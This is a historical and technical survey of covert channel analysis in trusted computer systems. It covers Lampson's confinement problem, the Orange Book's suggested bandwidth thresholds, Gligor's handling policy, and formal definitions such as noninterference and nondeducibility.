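# Covert channel analysis and bandwidth thresholds in trusted-system evaluation

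## The confinement problem and what a covert channel is

A covert channel is a communication path that lets a process (a running program) transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. It usually relies on a property of the system that was not designed to carry messages, such as whether a disk is full, whether a file is open, or how long the machine takes to answer a request. One program changes this property and another detects the change, and if they repeat this often enough, they can transfer a whole document. From the 1970s onwards, computer security evaluators in the United States developed procedures for finding these channels, calculating how many bits per second each could carry, and deciding which were slow enough to tolerate.

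### Lampson's question

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the problem to the open literature. In it, a customer gives private data to a service, which is a program that somebody else wrote and owns. The service can do harm in two ways. It can give wrong answers, which the customer can use as evidence when claiming compensation. Or it can send the data to its owner, in which case the customer will probably never find out. Confinement means preventing this second harm by making the program unable to pass the data it handles to anyone except its authorised caller. Lampson accepted that a confined program might stop working or be caught trying to escape, but required that no program, however devious its author, succeed in leaking data.

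Lampson listed seven ways a service can leak data, numbered from 0. The first four are obvious. A service with its own memory can hold the data until its owner next calls it. It can also write to a permanent file in the owner's directory, write to a temporary file that the owner checks for at intervals, or send a message to the owner's process. The next is less obvious. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill for the service, so the service can encode data in it. A fixed bill format reduces this leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more drastic steps.

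The last two leaks, which Lampson credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, send data without putting it in a message, file or document. The first exploits file locks. Suppose the operating system refuses to let one program write a file while another is reading it, and the service has permission to read some files that its owner can write. The service never writes anything, but while it holds one of these files open, the owner's program cannot open that file for writing and can detect the failure. A file the service holds open can therefore stand for 1, and a closed file for 0. The owner's program reads the value by trying to open the file, which fails if the value is 1. If the attempt succeeds, the value is 0 and the program closes the file again at once.

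One such file carries the data. Two more, which Lampson named sendclock and receiveclock, keep the programs in step, so that the receiver neither misses a bit nor reads the same one twice. A single bit crosses like this:

1. The service sets the data file to the bit it wants to send, then sets sendclock to 1.
2. The owner's program, which has been testing sendclock, finds it at 1, reads the data file and sets receiveclock to 1.
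3. The service finds receiveclock at 1 and returns sendclock to 0.
4. The owner's program finds sendclock at 0 and returns receiveclock to 0.
5. The service finds receiveclock at 0 and starts on the next bit.

In Fraser's other leak, the service varies the load on the machine by alternating between heavy computing and heavy input and output, or by changing its paging rate, which is how often it makes the system fetch blocks of memory from disk. Any other program running at the time can detect the resulting changes in speed. Other users' work disturbs this signal, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can still send a message reliably if the service has any effect on performance, however small. The message may take a very long time to get through.

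Lampson sorted the seven leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the operating system stores that the service can change and an outside program can read, such as the file locks. Legitimate channels are the outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are things nobody intended for information transfer at all, and the only example on the list is the load on the system.

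Total isolation, in which a confined program cannot call any other program, would prevent leaks but is useless in practice because even opening a file requires a call to the operating system. A looser rule allows calls to programs that are themselves confined or trusted, so the customer must trust the supervisor, the core of the operating system. Lampson thought a supervisor could deal with storage channels by fairly simple means. For example, it can prevent the file-lock leak by giving the confined program a private copy of any file that someone else wants to write, so that the writer never sees an error. Identifying everything the supervisor stores was harder, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

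Lampson proposed "masking" to prevent leaks through the bill and the system load. The caller decides in advance what the bill will be and how the program will load the machine, and the supervisor enforces this, slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic where necessary. This could be very inefficient. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested in one sentence a less demanding alternative, which was to bound the capacity of the covert channels. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information with negligible error. US evaluators later adopted this alternative.

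The meaning of "covert" changed after Lampson. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, replaced the word with "timing channel" and warned readers that usage varied. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, still treated "covert" and "timing" as synonyms. A year later the Defense Department's evaluation criteria, the Orange Book, adopted the broad definition that opens this section, which also includes storage channels. By the time Millen wrote *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, researchers counted both storage and timing channels as covert and had moved Lampson's legitimate channels into a separate subject, information hiding, in which two parties are allowed to communicate but hide forbidden content in their permitted messages. Readers of the older papers therefore have to check which sense each one uses.

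### Multilevel systems and the Trojan horse

Lampson wrote about customers and vendors, but the military needed an answer soonest. As Landwehr describes it, US classified information carries a sensitivity level (confidential, secret or top secret, with unclassified below them) and sometimes one or more compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons. People hold clearances of the same form. One classification dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. A multilevel system holds data of several classifications at once and serves users whose clearances do not cover all of it.

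Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the mathematical model that most designers of such systems went on to use. The model consists mostly of two rules. If C(S) is the clearance of a process and C(O) is the classification of an object such as a file, the process may read the object only if C(O) ≤ C(S) and may write to it only if C(S) ≤ C(O), where ≤ means "is dominated by". People usually shorten these rules to "no read up, no write down". The second rule is also called the *-property, pronounced "star property".

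The no-read-up rule is intuitive. The no-write-down rule guards against Trojan horses, which are programs that do their apparent job while secretly working for an attacker. It is not aimed at people with secret clearances, who are already trusted with secrets and could memorise one and type it out at home. Loepere (1984), in *Covert Channel Analysis*, an internal bulletin for the Multics operating system, explained that even a well-run site should expect Trojan horses because most programs, even on secure systems, probably come from people with comparatively low clearances. When a highly cleared user runs a Trojan horse, it gains that user's right to read secret files and tries to copy them to a place its author can read, but the no-write-down rule blocks the copy.

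In this report, High is the process cleared for secret data, which sends over the covert channel, and Low is the process with a lower clearance, which receives. Typically, High is a Trojan horse that an innocent user has started, and Low belongs to the Trojan horse's author. The trusted computing base (TCB), which stands between them, is the hardware and software that enforce the policy and must work correctly for the policy to hold.

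The two rules are mandatory, meaning that they bind every process regardless of what a file's owner wants. Most ordinary computers rely on discretionary control, where owners decide who may read their files. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, argues that covert channels have no relevance to a system with discretionary control alone. A Trojan horse on such a system runs with its user's full authority, so it can put the data in a file and give the Trojan horse's author permission to read it, without having to signal through disk space. Covert channels become important once a mandatory policy has blocked these direct routes, because they are the routes that remain.

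For the same reason, what counts as a covert channel depends on the policy. Gligor compares a policy that forbids all communication between two processes with a multilevel policy that allows communication from Low to High. The same operating system may have more covert channels under the first policy, because some of the flows it forbids are legal under the second.

### Lipner's reply

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, that the military rules and confinement have the same goal, to stop information flowing from one program to another. Purdue University's lecture notes, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, explain the argument that the *-property should therefore close the storage channels. If every object that can store information has a classification and the rule applies to all of them, High has nowhere to write that Low can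 read. Identifying all the objects is hard, but Lipner thought designers could do it.

Lipner suggested that the "high water mark" rule, which gives each new object the highest classification its creator has read so far, would serve as well as the *-property. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, identified a flaw in this rule. If Low can detect that objects exist, even objects it cannot read, then High can send a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects for Low to count. Saltzer accepted that the *-property avoids this problem, since it appears to prohibit detectable creation, and proposed renaming that property the "confinement property".

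Millen's story is harder to reconcile with Lipner's claim. Millen had just proved that an experimental security kernel at the research company MITRE satisfied the Bell and LaPadula model. At a meeting, the kernel's designer explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. Both were right, because such a proof covers only what the model treats as objects with classifications, and the disk quota was evidently not among them. Loepere describes storage channels in general as relying on a piece of system information that processes can set and sense and that carries no label. So Lipner's claim holds only for what the designers have thought to label, and the main task is to find the rest.

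Lipner was pessimistic from the start about closing channels that use time. A process can read a clock, or count the instructions it has executed and use those as a clock. It can also affect timing by waiting for a set period or by running a set number of instructions and then stopping. To prevent this, the system would have to give each process a virtual time that depends only on that process's own activity. Even then, a user at the terminal could measure real time with a wristwatch. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, quotes Lipner's view that closing the covert channel (in Lampson's sense) seems to bring "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lipner thought it might be impossible where processes share physical hardware.

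### A storage channel and a timing channel

A storage channel is a covert channel in which one process changes a stored value or state and another reads it. The classic examples are a shared table of fixed size and a shared disk. Loepere's version uses a disk pack that few other processes use. To send a 1, High takes the last free record on the pack; to send a 0, High leaves it free. Low then requests a record. If the system refuses, Low notes a 1. If it grants the request, Low notes a 0 and gives the record back. Low thus receives information from High without reading any of High's files, by making a request for disk space that any program may make.

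A timing channel is a covert channel in which one process affects how long something takes and another measures it. The standard example is processor scheduling. On a machine with one processor, the operating system lets processes take turns, each for a slice of time called a quantum, typically 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. In one of two methods Gligor describes, High signals by varying how much of its quantum it uses. It runs for a short time to send a 0 or a longer time to send a 1, then sleeps until its next turn, and Low measures how long it waited for the processor. If High and Low are the only processes on the machine, Low can decode every bit correctly for some quantum sizes.

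In the second, High and Low agree beforehand on a series of times t₁, t₂, t₃, … High runs at time tᵢ if the i-th bit is a 1 and blocks itself if it is a 0. Low tries to run at the same times. Two processes cannot run on one processor at once, so Low records a 1 whenever it cannot run. Adding processors does little to close the channel, because they still share a path to memory and each can slow the others by using it.

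This channel illustrates the penalty Lipner had in mind. T. H. Van Vleck points out on Multicians, a website about Multics, that the scheduler could close it only by reserving time slots for High in advance and leaving the processor idle whenever High did not use them, rather than giving Low the spare time.

### Keeping sender and receiver in step

All these schemes need High and Low to agree on when a bit is ready and when Low has taken it. This generally requires two signals besides the data, one in each direction, such as Lampson's sendclock and receiveclock. A multilevel system makes this easier for the attacker because its policy permits messages from Low to High. Low can acknowledge each bit with an ordinary legal message, so of the two signals, only the one from High to Low has to be covert. High can also mix the synchronising information into the data, as network packets do with their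 formatting bits, though this slows the channel, or both processes can watch a clock.

That last option is why Gligor says there is no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if the two sides stay in step by each consulting a clock instead of using synchronization variables, and restoring the variables makes it a storage channel again. A timing channel also always depends on some stored state, even if that state lasts only until Low has sensed it.

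Some covert channels do not fit neatly into either the storage or the timing category. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes one that uses a disk drive's arm. High and Low share cylinders 100 to 200 of a disk, and the drive serves requests in the order in which its arm reaches them. Low reads cylinder 150, which leaves the arm there. High then reads cylinder 140 to send a 1, or cylinder 160 to send a 0. Low next requests cylinders 139 and 161 together. If 139 comes back first, the arm was at 140 and the bit was a 1; if 161 comes back first, the bit was a 0. This resembles a storage channel because Low uses no clock and the arm's position is a stored state, but it also resembles a timing channel because Low reads the bit from the order of two events. Wray (1992) used channels with this mixed character to argue that the traditional division does not hold up, and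 Millen joked about the field's inability to tell the two kinds apart.

The division between storage and timing channels survives because it roughly matches what the available tools can do. Rushby wanted to prove that a kernel keeps its users completely isolated, and first wrote a definition under which nothing one user does can alter the sequence of outputs another user sees. Rushby then weakened the definition so that the proof would ignore how long each output lasted. The stronger version would also have ruled out timing channels, but no kernel of the kind under study could have met it, because users who take turns on one machine affect how long the others wait. A designer could hope to prove that storage channels were absent, but Rushby wrote that timing channels were usually treated ad hoc, by adding noise and lowering the rate.

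### Noise

A channel is noiseless if the receiver decodes every bit correctly with probability 1, whatever other processes on the system are doing. Otherwise it is noisy. Gligor's example of a noiseless channel comes from UNIX, where users cannot delete a non-empty directory. Low owns a directory classified at a higher level than Low itself. High sends a bit by creating or removing a file in the directory, and Low reads the bit by trying to delete the directory and checking for an error. The directory is private, so no other user can interfere and Low receives every bit correctly. Multics did not have this channel because it allowed users to delete directories with their contents. Making the same change in UNIX would alter behaviour that existing programs might rely on.

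The processor channels are noisy, since any third process that takes a turn will upset Low's measurements, but timing channels can work even on a busy machine. In about 1976, according to the Multicians account, Van Vleck told a Honeywell colleague, Bob Mullen, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes running on a large Multics installation at MIT under average load. Text typed into the first came out of the second a few seconds later. The sender signaled by either reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file, and the receiver timed its own reads of the same pages to find out whether they were already in memory. Occasionally the two processes lost synchronization and an X appeared in place of a letter.

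Noise lowers a channel's rate because an error-correcting code uses some of its bits for correction. Mullen overstated the case in holding that noise was irrelevant to the rate, but a slower channel still delivers the message. Every step that either process took in Mullen's channel was legal, and the channel ran at about the speed of a teletype with a primitive code. Neither of them worked out how many bits per second it carried.

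## What the Orange Book required and the bit rates it suggested

From 1983, a company that wanted one of the US Defense Department's three highest security ratings for a computer system had to search for covert channels and work out how many bits per second each could carry, which Mullen and Van Vleck had not done. The rules appeared in the DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), which became known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The book also offers three bit rates as advice, 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second, which readers can easily mistake for limits that a system had to meet. The binding requirements contain no bit rate, and a rated system could have channels faster than 1 bit per second.

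### How the criteria took shape

The idea of logging the use of channels that designers could not remove came before any suggested bit rate. Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, set out seven levels of protection, from 0 to 6. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's writers, quotes the passage on storage channels. From level 4 upwards, a system had to be able to audit, or log, the use of these channels. Nibaldi reasoned that designers might be unable to remove a known channel without harming the system, because restricting how programs share a resource can rule out the best way to allocate it. A log would at least let someone determine the source and seriousness of a leak afterwards.

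By this time the field had adopted more modest goals. Every multilevel system needs processes that allocate shared resources. Schaefer recalls that analysts had shown attackers could always exploit these processes as covert channels, even when they worked as specified. This was one reason people began calling such systems "trusted" instead of "secure". A later history, *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), refers to the "practical infeasibility" of eliminating covert channels.

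The Defense Department set up its Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency in 1981, and a small group that included Nibaldi and Schaefer turned the seven levels into draft criteria. They released the first draft on 24 May 1982. For class B2, it called for mechanisms to record the use of any channel faster than "some clearly identified small bandwidth", but it did not give a figure. Evaluators used "bandwidth" to mean capacity.

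The Center asked for comments and received enough to fill several file drawers. Many reviewers complained about imprecise language. Some asked for guidelines on testing, configuring mandatory access controls, and covert channels, and the published book has a section on each. Schaefer's history of the drafts does not explain how the group chose the bit rates in the covert channel section, so the main evidence for that choice is the reasoning printed beside them.

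Jelen writes in *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, an article in an internal NSA journal, that the Orange Book's writers included a technique in the requirements only if at least three worked examples of it existed, because they thought it unfair to make a vendor do research to sell a product. This probably helps explain why the Orange Book requires developers to look for covert channels and measure them, which several projects had done, but does not require a system to be free of them.

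### What a developer had to do

The Orange Book has two parts. Part I (Sections 1 to 4) contains the criteria a product must meet for each rating, including the requirements for covert channel analysis, and states them with the word "shall". Part II contains the rationale and the guidelines for developers, including the suggested bit rates.

The Orange Book defined seven classes, D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1 in ascending order, and each kept the requirements of those below it. Requirements for covert channels first appeared at B2. This makes sense because covert channels matter only once a mandatory policy has closed the direct routes. Schaefer explains that a B1 system had to apply mandatory controls only to a defined subset of its users and objects, and that B2 extended them to everything visible outside the TCB.

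The wording changes little from one class to the next. In the 1985 text, reproduced in *The Rainbow Books*, an online collection of the Center's manuals, the developer of a B2 system must make "a thorough search for covert storage channels" and determine the maximum bandwidth of each by measurement or "engineering estimation". The B3 requirement is the same sentence without the word "storage", so it also covers timing channels. A1 adds a sentence requiring formal methods, which apply mathematical logic to a precise specification of the system.

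| Class | Search for | Determine | Be able to audit | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | Maximum rate of each channel found | Events that could be used in storage channels | Results of the analysis; trade-offs in restricting channels; auditable events; rates of storage channels that auditing cannot detect; tests of any measures that slow channels |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | As B2 | As B2, plus an alarm when security events pass a set threshold | As B2, with timing channels included in the analysis |
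| A1 | Storage and timing channels, using formal methods | As B2 | As B3 | As B3, with a justification for each known channel that remains |

The A1 entry needs qualification. The introduction to that class lets developers use informal techniques to identify timing channels, and the passage on possible classes beyond A1 leaves fuller treatment of these channels to the future. The audit requirement covers only storage channels, even at A1. A B3 or A1 developer therefore had to find timing channels and determine their rates, but the system did not have to be able to detect their use.

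The thresholds in the B3 alarm requirement concern auditable events of any kind and are unrelated to the rate of a covert channel. The system had to watch for an accumulation of events that might signal an imminent violation, notify the security administrator when the total passed a threshold, and take the least disruptive action to stop the events if they continued.

None of the requirements in the table sets an acceptance threshold, a bit rate below which an evaluator tolerates a known channel. As Part I is worded, a B2 developer who found a storage channel of 500 bits per second would have met every requirement for that channel by determining its rate, giving the system the means to audit it and documenting the trade-offs involved in slowing it down. A1 comes closest to an acceptance test, since the developer had to justify leaving a known channel in place, but the criteria do not define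 what counts as a justification. Part of the confusion between requirement and advice must come from the layout, because the paragraph requiring developers to determine the maximum rate ends with a bracketed cross-reference to the guideline in Part II, where the suggested rates are listed.

The thresholds apply to a channel's maximum bandwidth, which Gligor advises developers to calculate by assuming that the channel is noiseless and that no other process delays High or Low. An attacker on a busy machine might get a much lower rate.

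### The three rates in Section 8

The bit rates come from Section 8, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which is five paragraphs long. In it the Center starts from a trade-off. A slow channel is less of a threat than a fast one, but for many types of channel, the techniques that push the rate below a certain point also slow the machine down for its legitimate users. That point varies with the channel and with the architecture of the system. The Center wanted to give developers an idea of how high a "high" rate was, and offered three figures:

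- A rate of more than 100 bits per second is "high", and a multilevel system that holds classified or sensitive information should not contain channels with high rates.
- A maximum rate of less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most application environments.
- Where a channel's rate may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, the TCB should, wherever possible, provide the capability to audit its use.

A page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each contains 16,000 bits. A covert channel would leak it in under three minutes at 100 bits per second, about four and a half hours at 1 bit per second, and nearly two days at 0.1 bits per second.

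The Center chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It did not seem appropriate to the Center to call a system "secure" if information could leak as fast as a commonly used device normally output it. Mullen's teletype-speed channel at MIT was near that threshold.

The Center based the figure of 1 bit per second on cost. It said that any multilevel system has a number of fairly slow channels that are deeply ingrained in its design and could be very expensive to slow further. The guideline contains no estimate of that expense or of the harm that a leak of 1 bit per second could do.

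On the threshold of 0.1 bits per second, the Center conceded that some systems could not remove every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably, but held that these systems could audit those channels without slowing down. An administrator could then detect a significant leak and use procedural measures against it. This is a reason for auditing, but it does not explain why auditing should begin at 0.1 bits per second.

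The three figures leave a wide gap between the bandwidths the Center called "high" and those it called acceptable. A channel of 20 bits per second falls in this gap, and the only advice that clearly applies is to make it auditable. A channel of 0.5 bits per second is acceptable in most environments but should still be auditable.

The comparison with terminals became dated. By 1993 Gligor was adding the word "old" before "computer terminals" when he repeated it. Taken literally, the argument would raise the threshold for a "high" bandwidth with each faster generation of terminals, although the documents at risk would be no longer than before. The speed of terminals has no obvious connection with how much damage a leak does.

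The numbers nevertheless stayed the same in the book's only revision. Department of Defense (1985) reissued the criteria as a department standard, and a directive required the whole department to use them. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the differences between the two editions, records no change to Section 8, which contains the numbers, though it does record revised advice in Section 9 on how many classification levels and categories a system should support.

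### Eliminate, limit, audit or ignore

Gligor's guide of 1993, which bears the number NCSC-TG-030, explained the covert channel requirements to vendors and evaluators. It had no binding force, since a product still had to satisfy the Orange Book and nothing else. Its contribution was to combine the audit and documentation requirements with the advice in Section 8, and to derive from them a policy for handling each known channel:

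1. If the rate is over 0.1 bits per second, eliminate the channel wherever possible.
2. If elimination is not possible, reduce the maximum rate to 1 bit per second or less, again wherever possible.
3. If the rate is over 0.1 bits per second, deter people from using the channel by auditing it.
4. If the rate is under 0.1 bits per second, ignore the channel. Gligor calls this a "don't care" policy.

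Gligor presents this approach as Section 8's suggestion, but the approach is stricter. Under Section 8, a channel of 0.5 bits per second is acceptable in most environments, whereas the first step of this approach would remove it if possible.

The guide then gives a more general version that replaces the numbers with a lower limit b and an upper limit B. A channel slower than b is acceptable. The system must be able to audit storage channels faster than b, and administrators should audit them. The vendor must document the rates of any such channels that the system cannot audit. Any channel faster than B, whether storage or timing, is a significant threat, and designers should eliminate it or reduce its rate to B wherever possible.

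With b at 0.1 and B at 1, the two versions differ slightly. Under the general one, the channel of 0.5 bits per second can stay if its use is auditable. The general version is also stricter than Section 8 on faster channels, because a "significant threat" begins at 1 bit per second, whereas the Center's "high" began at 100. An engineer with a channel of 20 bits per second would have found no clear verdict in the Orange Book, but a fairly clear instruction in the guide to slow it down.

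The instruction still allowed exceptions, because the words "wherever possible" made B a target rather than a strict limit. Gligor acknowledges that the policy allows storage channels that nobody can audit, and storage and timing channels faster than 1 bit per second in a secure system.

Gligor also conceded in the guide that the values 0.1 and 1 are "not justified based on any specific policy". Their only basis was the reasoning in Section 8. The admission is notable because the guide came from the organisation that had published the figures, by then renamed the National Computer Security Center. An evaluator who relied on 1 bit per second was therefore using a rule of thumb from 1983, with no analysis of the harm a leak at that rate would do.

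Gligor objected to more than the particular values. The danger from a channel depends on what data the system holds, so a rate that is harmless for a large archive of satellite images can be far too fast for encryption keys. The danger also depends on how hard the channel is to use and whether an attacker can run it in parallel with others. Designers and evaluators know little of this in advance. Gligor therefore recommended building adjustable delays into the system where practical, so that each site's administrators could slow its channels as much as needed.

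The guide also warns that it might not contain the Center's current policy on covert channel rates, which was subject to change, and tells readers to ask the Center. The figures in use in 1993 may therefore have differed from the printed ones, but neither the 1985 edition nor the guide contains replacements.

### Who decided what was tolerable

The Orange Book could omit a limit because a rating did not authorize anyone to use a system. The Center evaluated a product without regard to where it would run, and reported its class, strengths and weaknesses. An accreditor, the official who approved a particular installation, then had to judge whether the product was safe enough there before anyone could process classified data on it. The 1985 edition added a sentence making accreditors ultimately responsible for specifying the security of the systems they accredit. Gligor applied this to bit rates,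 arguing that the limits b and B lay outside the scope of the Orange Book and that accreditors should set them for the threats their own installations faced.

This division of labour explains why vendors had to document the channels and their rates, which an accreditor would need as evidence. Gligor wanted vendors to record the speed of the components, the configuration, the sizes of memory and cache, and how much the results would change if any of these did. Without this information, an accreditor could not tell how fast a channel would be on the installed machine. The same operating system can have faster channels on faster hardware, so a channel below a limit in the vendor's laboratory might exceed it at the site.

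It also gave the accreditor a difficult job. Schaefer recalls that Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, had argued for a small number of ranked classes because procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical designs. The classes spared them that comparison, but accreditors had no similar help. They received a list of channels and rates, along with three figures from Section 8 that were based mostly on terminal speeds and engineering cost. Many accreditors may well have simply used those figures.

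The Orange Book also let sites decide whether to audit storage channels, requiring only that a system be able to do so. Gligor thought this weakened auditing as a deterrent, even apart from the difficulty of telling a covert signal from ordinary use of the same operations. A site could run a B2 system with a documented storage channel of 50 bits per second and leave auditing off, and the product would still meet the covert channel requirements for its class.

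## Noninterference and other formal definitions of no leakage

A developer seeking class A1 had to use formal methods in the search for covert channels, and a formal proof needs an exact statement of the property to be proved. The Bell and LaPadula rules were not enough, since Millen's kernel at MITRE satisfied them and still leaked through its disk quota. In the 1980s researchers looked for a definition of "no leakage" that referred only to what users do and see, without depending on files and labels. Most later work builds on noninterference, the property that nothing High does changes anything Low can observe.

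### What access rules leave out

Access rules cover only labelled objects, so they did not cover the disk quota. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, described two further weaknesses, both in the Bell and LaPadula model. The model does not define "observe" and "alter", so a perverse designer could swap their meanings and satisfy every rule with a system in which High writes to Low's files. It also does not treat the table of access permissions as an object, and two of the operations Bell and LaPadula published for changing that table allow insecure flows.

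Rushby also proved that the access rules guarantee noninterference if the system meets three extra conditions: the result of a process's action depends only on objects the process is allowed to observe, any new value the process writes depends only on those objects, and the process changes only objects it is allowed to alter. The disk quota breaks these conditions however the designers label it. High's requests alter the quota, so the quota's label must be at least as high as High's clearance, but Low's error message depends on the quota, so the label must be no higher than Low's clearance. Lipner's remedy of labelling everything would therefore expose this channel, but the designers would still have to change how the quota works to close it.

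### Deleting High's inputs

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) started from an ordinary state machine with a set of users, a set of commands and a set of states, one of which is the starting state. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives the output each user sees in each state. A history w is a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it.

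Write out(w, Low) for what Low sees after the machine has run the history w, and purge(w) for the same history with all of High's commands deleted. High does not interfere with Low if, for every possible history w,

out(w, Low) = out(purge(w), Low).

Under noninterference, Low sees exactly what it would have seen if High had never used the machine. For example, if High can create and delete a file that did not exist at the start, Low must get the answer that the file does not exist, whatever High has done.

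Goguen and Meseguer defined a security policy as a set of noninterference statements. For every pair of levels x and y where y does not dominate x, a multilevel policy prohibits users at x or above from interfering with users at y or below. Low may still affect what High sees.

Noninterference is stricter than the Bell and LaPadula rules in most respects, but Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* describes one case in which it is looser. Noninterference allows a Low user to copy one High file to another because Low learns nothing from the copy, whereas the no-read-up rule forbids it.

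Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) gives an example of a machine that fails the test. It has two states, 0 and 1, and starts in 0. Any user can issue its only command, "flip", which switches the state. Every user sees the current state.

| History | Low sees | Purged history | Low sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| High flips | 1 | (empty) | 0 |
| High flips twice | 0 | (empty) | 0 |
| Low flips, then High flips | 0 | Low flips | 1 |

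The machine fails noninterference if even one history gives different outputs, and the table contains two. A designer could repair the machine by giving it two bits. Bit a changes only when Low flips, and Low sees only a. Bit b changes when anyone flips, and only High sees b. Deleting High's commands then has no effect on a.

### From whole histories to single steps

The definition covers every possible history, and there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer dealt with this in a later paper through an "unwinding theorem", which replaces the claim about histories with checks on single steps. In Rushby's version, the analyst first decides which states look the same to Low, and then proves three things:

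- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same to Low, any command from Low produces the same output in both.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look the same to Low and the same command runs in both, the resulting states also look the same to Low.
- **Local respect:** a command from High leads to a state that looks the same to Low as the one before it.

Local respect, step consistency and output consistency are together sufficient for noninterference. The proof runs the full history and the purged history side by side from the same starting state. When the next command is High's, only the full run executes it, and local respect keeps the two states looking the same to Low. When the next command is Low's, both runs execute it, and step consistency keeps the states looking the same to Low. At the end, output consistency means that Low gets the same output from both runs.

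In the repaired machine, states with the same bit a look the same to Low, and all three conditions hold. The original machine cannot meet all three. Low's output differs between states 0 and 1, so those states cannot look the same to Low, but High can move the machine from one to the other with a flip.

Rushby proved that every secure machine has some grouping of states that passes these checks, but the analyst still has to find it. Millen later recalled this as the practical drawback of unwinding. Analysts who missed the best grouping ended up with "formal flows", apparent channels that no program could use. Automated flow-analysis tools also produced formal flows.

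### The link with capacity

Noninterference is a pass-or-fail test. A machine that leaks one bit a year fails, and so does one that leaks a million bits a second, so the test alone could not help an accreditor decide which channels to tolerate. Millen's 1987 paper connected noninterference to Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how much information a channel can carry.

Millen treated the whole machine as a channel. A trial is the period that ends when Low receives an output. The channel's input, X, is everything High types during the trial, and its output, Y, is what Low sees. Everyone else's inputs, V, act as noise. The mutual information between X and Y is the average number of bits Low learns about X from Y. The capacity is the largest mutual information High can achieve by choosing its inputs.

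If High does not interfere with Low, then everyone else's inputs, V, alone determine what Low observes, Y. If High's inputs, X, are also independent of V, Low can learn nothing about X from Y, and the information flow is zero. Millen needed this second condition because otherwise Low could learn about High by watching someone whose behaviour happened to match High's.

The converse is false, and the flip machine shows why. Suppose a third user also flips the state, and Low can neither see nor predict how often. If the number of flips by everyone except High is equally likely to be odd or even, Low sees 0 half the time and 1 half the time whatever High does. Noninterference fails, but no information gets through. If Low knows the number of other flips, the machine carries one bit per trial. In between, where q is the probability that the number is even, Millen found the capacity to be

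C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

When q is 0.9, this is about 0.53 bits per trial. Converting it to bits per second requires knowing how often Low looks, which is part of the practical methods for calculating capacity.

Millen called noninterference "pessimistic" because it implicitly assumes that an attacker may know or control what all the other users do. This is reasonable for a Trojan horse on a shared machine, since the attacker can wait for a night when few others are using it. The assumption also makes a proof of noninterference a stronger guarantee than a measured capacity of zero, which may hold only for the workload the analyst assumed.

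### Machines that make choices

Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same output. Many real systems are nondeterministic, at least at the level of detail we describe them. A specification may leave the order of two events open, or a program may use random numbers, so there is no single output to compare.

In 1986, David Sutherland proposed an alternative that became known as nondeducibility. A system satisfies it if Low's observations never allow Low to rule out any sequence of High inputs. The Purdue notes illustrate it with a cipher. One High user writes a message and another supplies a random bit for each bit of it. The machine sends Low a 0 if the two bits match and a 1 if they differ. Deleting High's inputs would change what Low receives, so the system fails noninterference, although Low cannot learn anything from a properly encrypted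 message. The system satisfies nondeducibility because any message could have produced any output.

The cipher still satisfies nondeducibility if its "random" bits are 0 in 99% of cases, because no message is strictly impossible, yet Low can read nearly the whole message. The cipher combines its inputs just as the flip machine does, so Millen's formula applies with q at 0.99 and gives a capacity of about 0.92 bits for every bit sent. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, made the more basic objection that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing. Under Sutherland's definition, information that flows from one party to another automatically flows back too, which is odd for a model of a system that permits flow in only one direction.

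Wittbold and Johnson showed in 1990 that adding perfectly random bits may not prevent a leak. Suppose Low sees a 1 when High's input differs from a random bit and a 0 when the two match. If High can see each random bit before choosing the input, High can send Low any message without error. The system still passes Sutherland's test, because either input could have produced what Low saw. Wittbold and Johnson therefore required that whatever Low observes be compatible with every strategy High could have followed, where a strategy is a rule for choosing High's next input from what High has seen so far. This system fails that requirement, because a Low user who sees a 1 can rule out the strategy of always sending 0.

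Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that connecting two secure components can produce an insecure system. In a simplified version of his example, each of two machines counts the High messages that enter and leave it, and outputs to Low whether the total is odd or even. Each machine also sends out a random number of High messages, so its total reveals nothing about its inputs. Suppose each machine sends its High messages to the other, and High's own inputs enter only the first machine. Every message between the machines then counts in both totals, so if one total is odd and the other even, Low knows that High sent an odd number of inputs.

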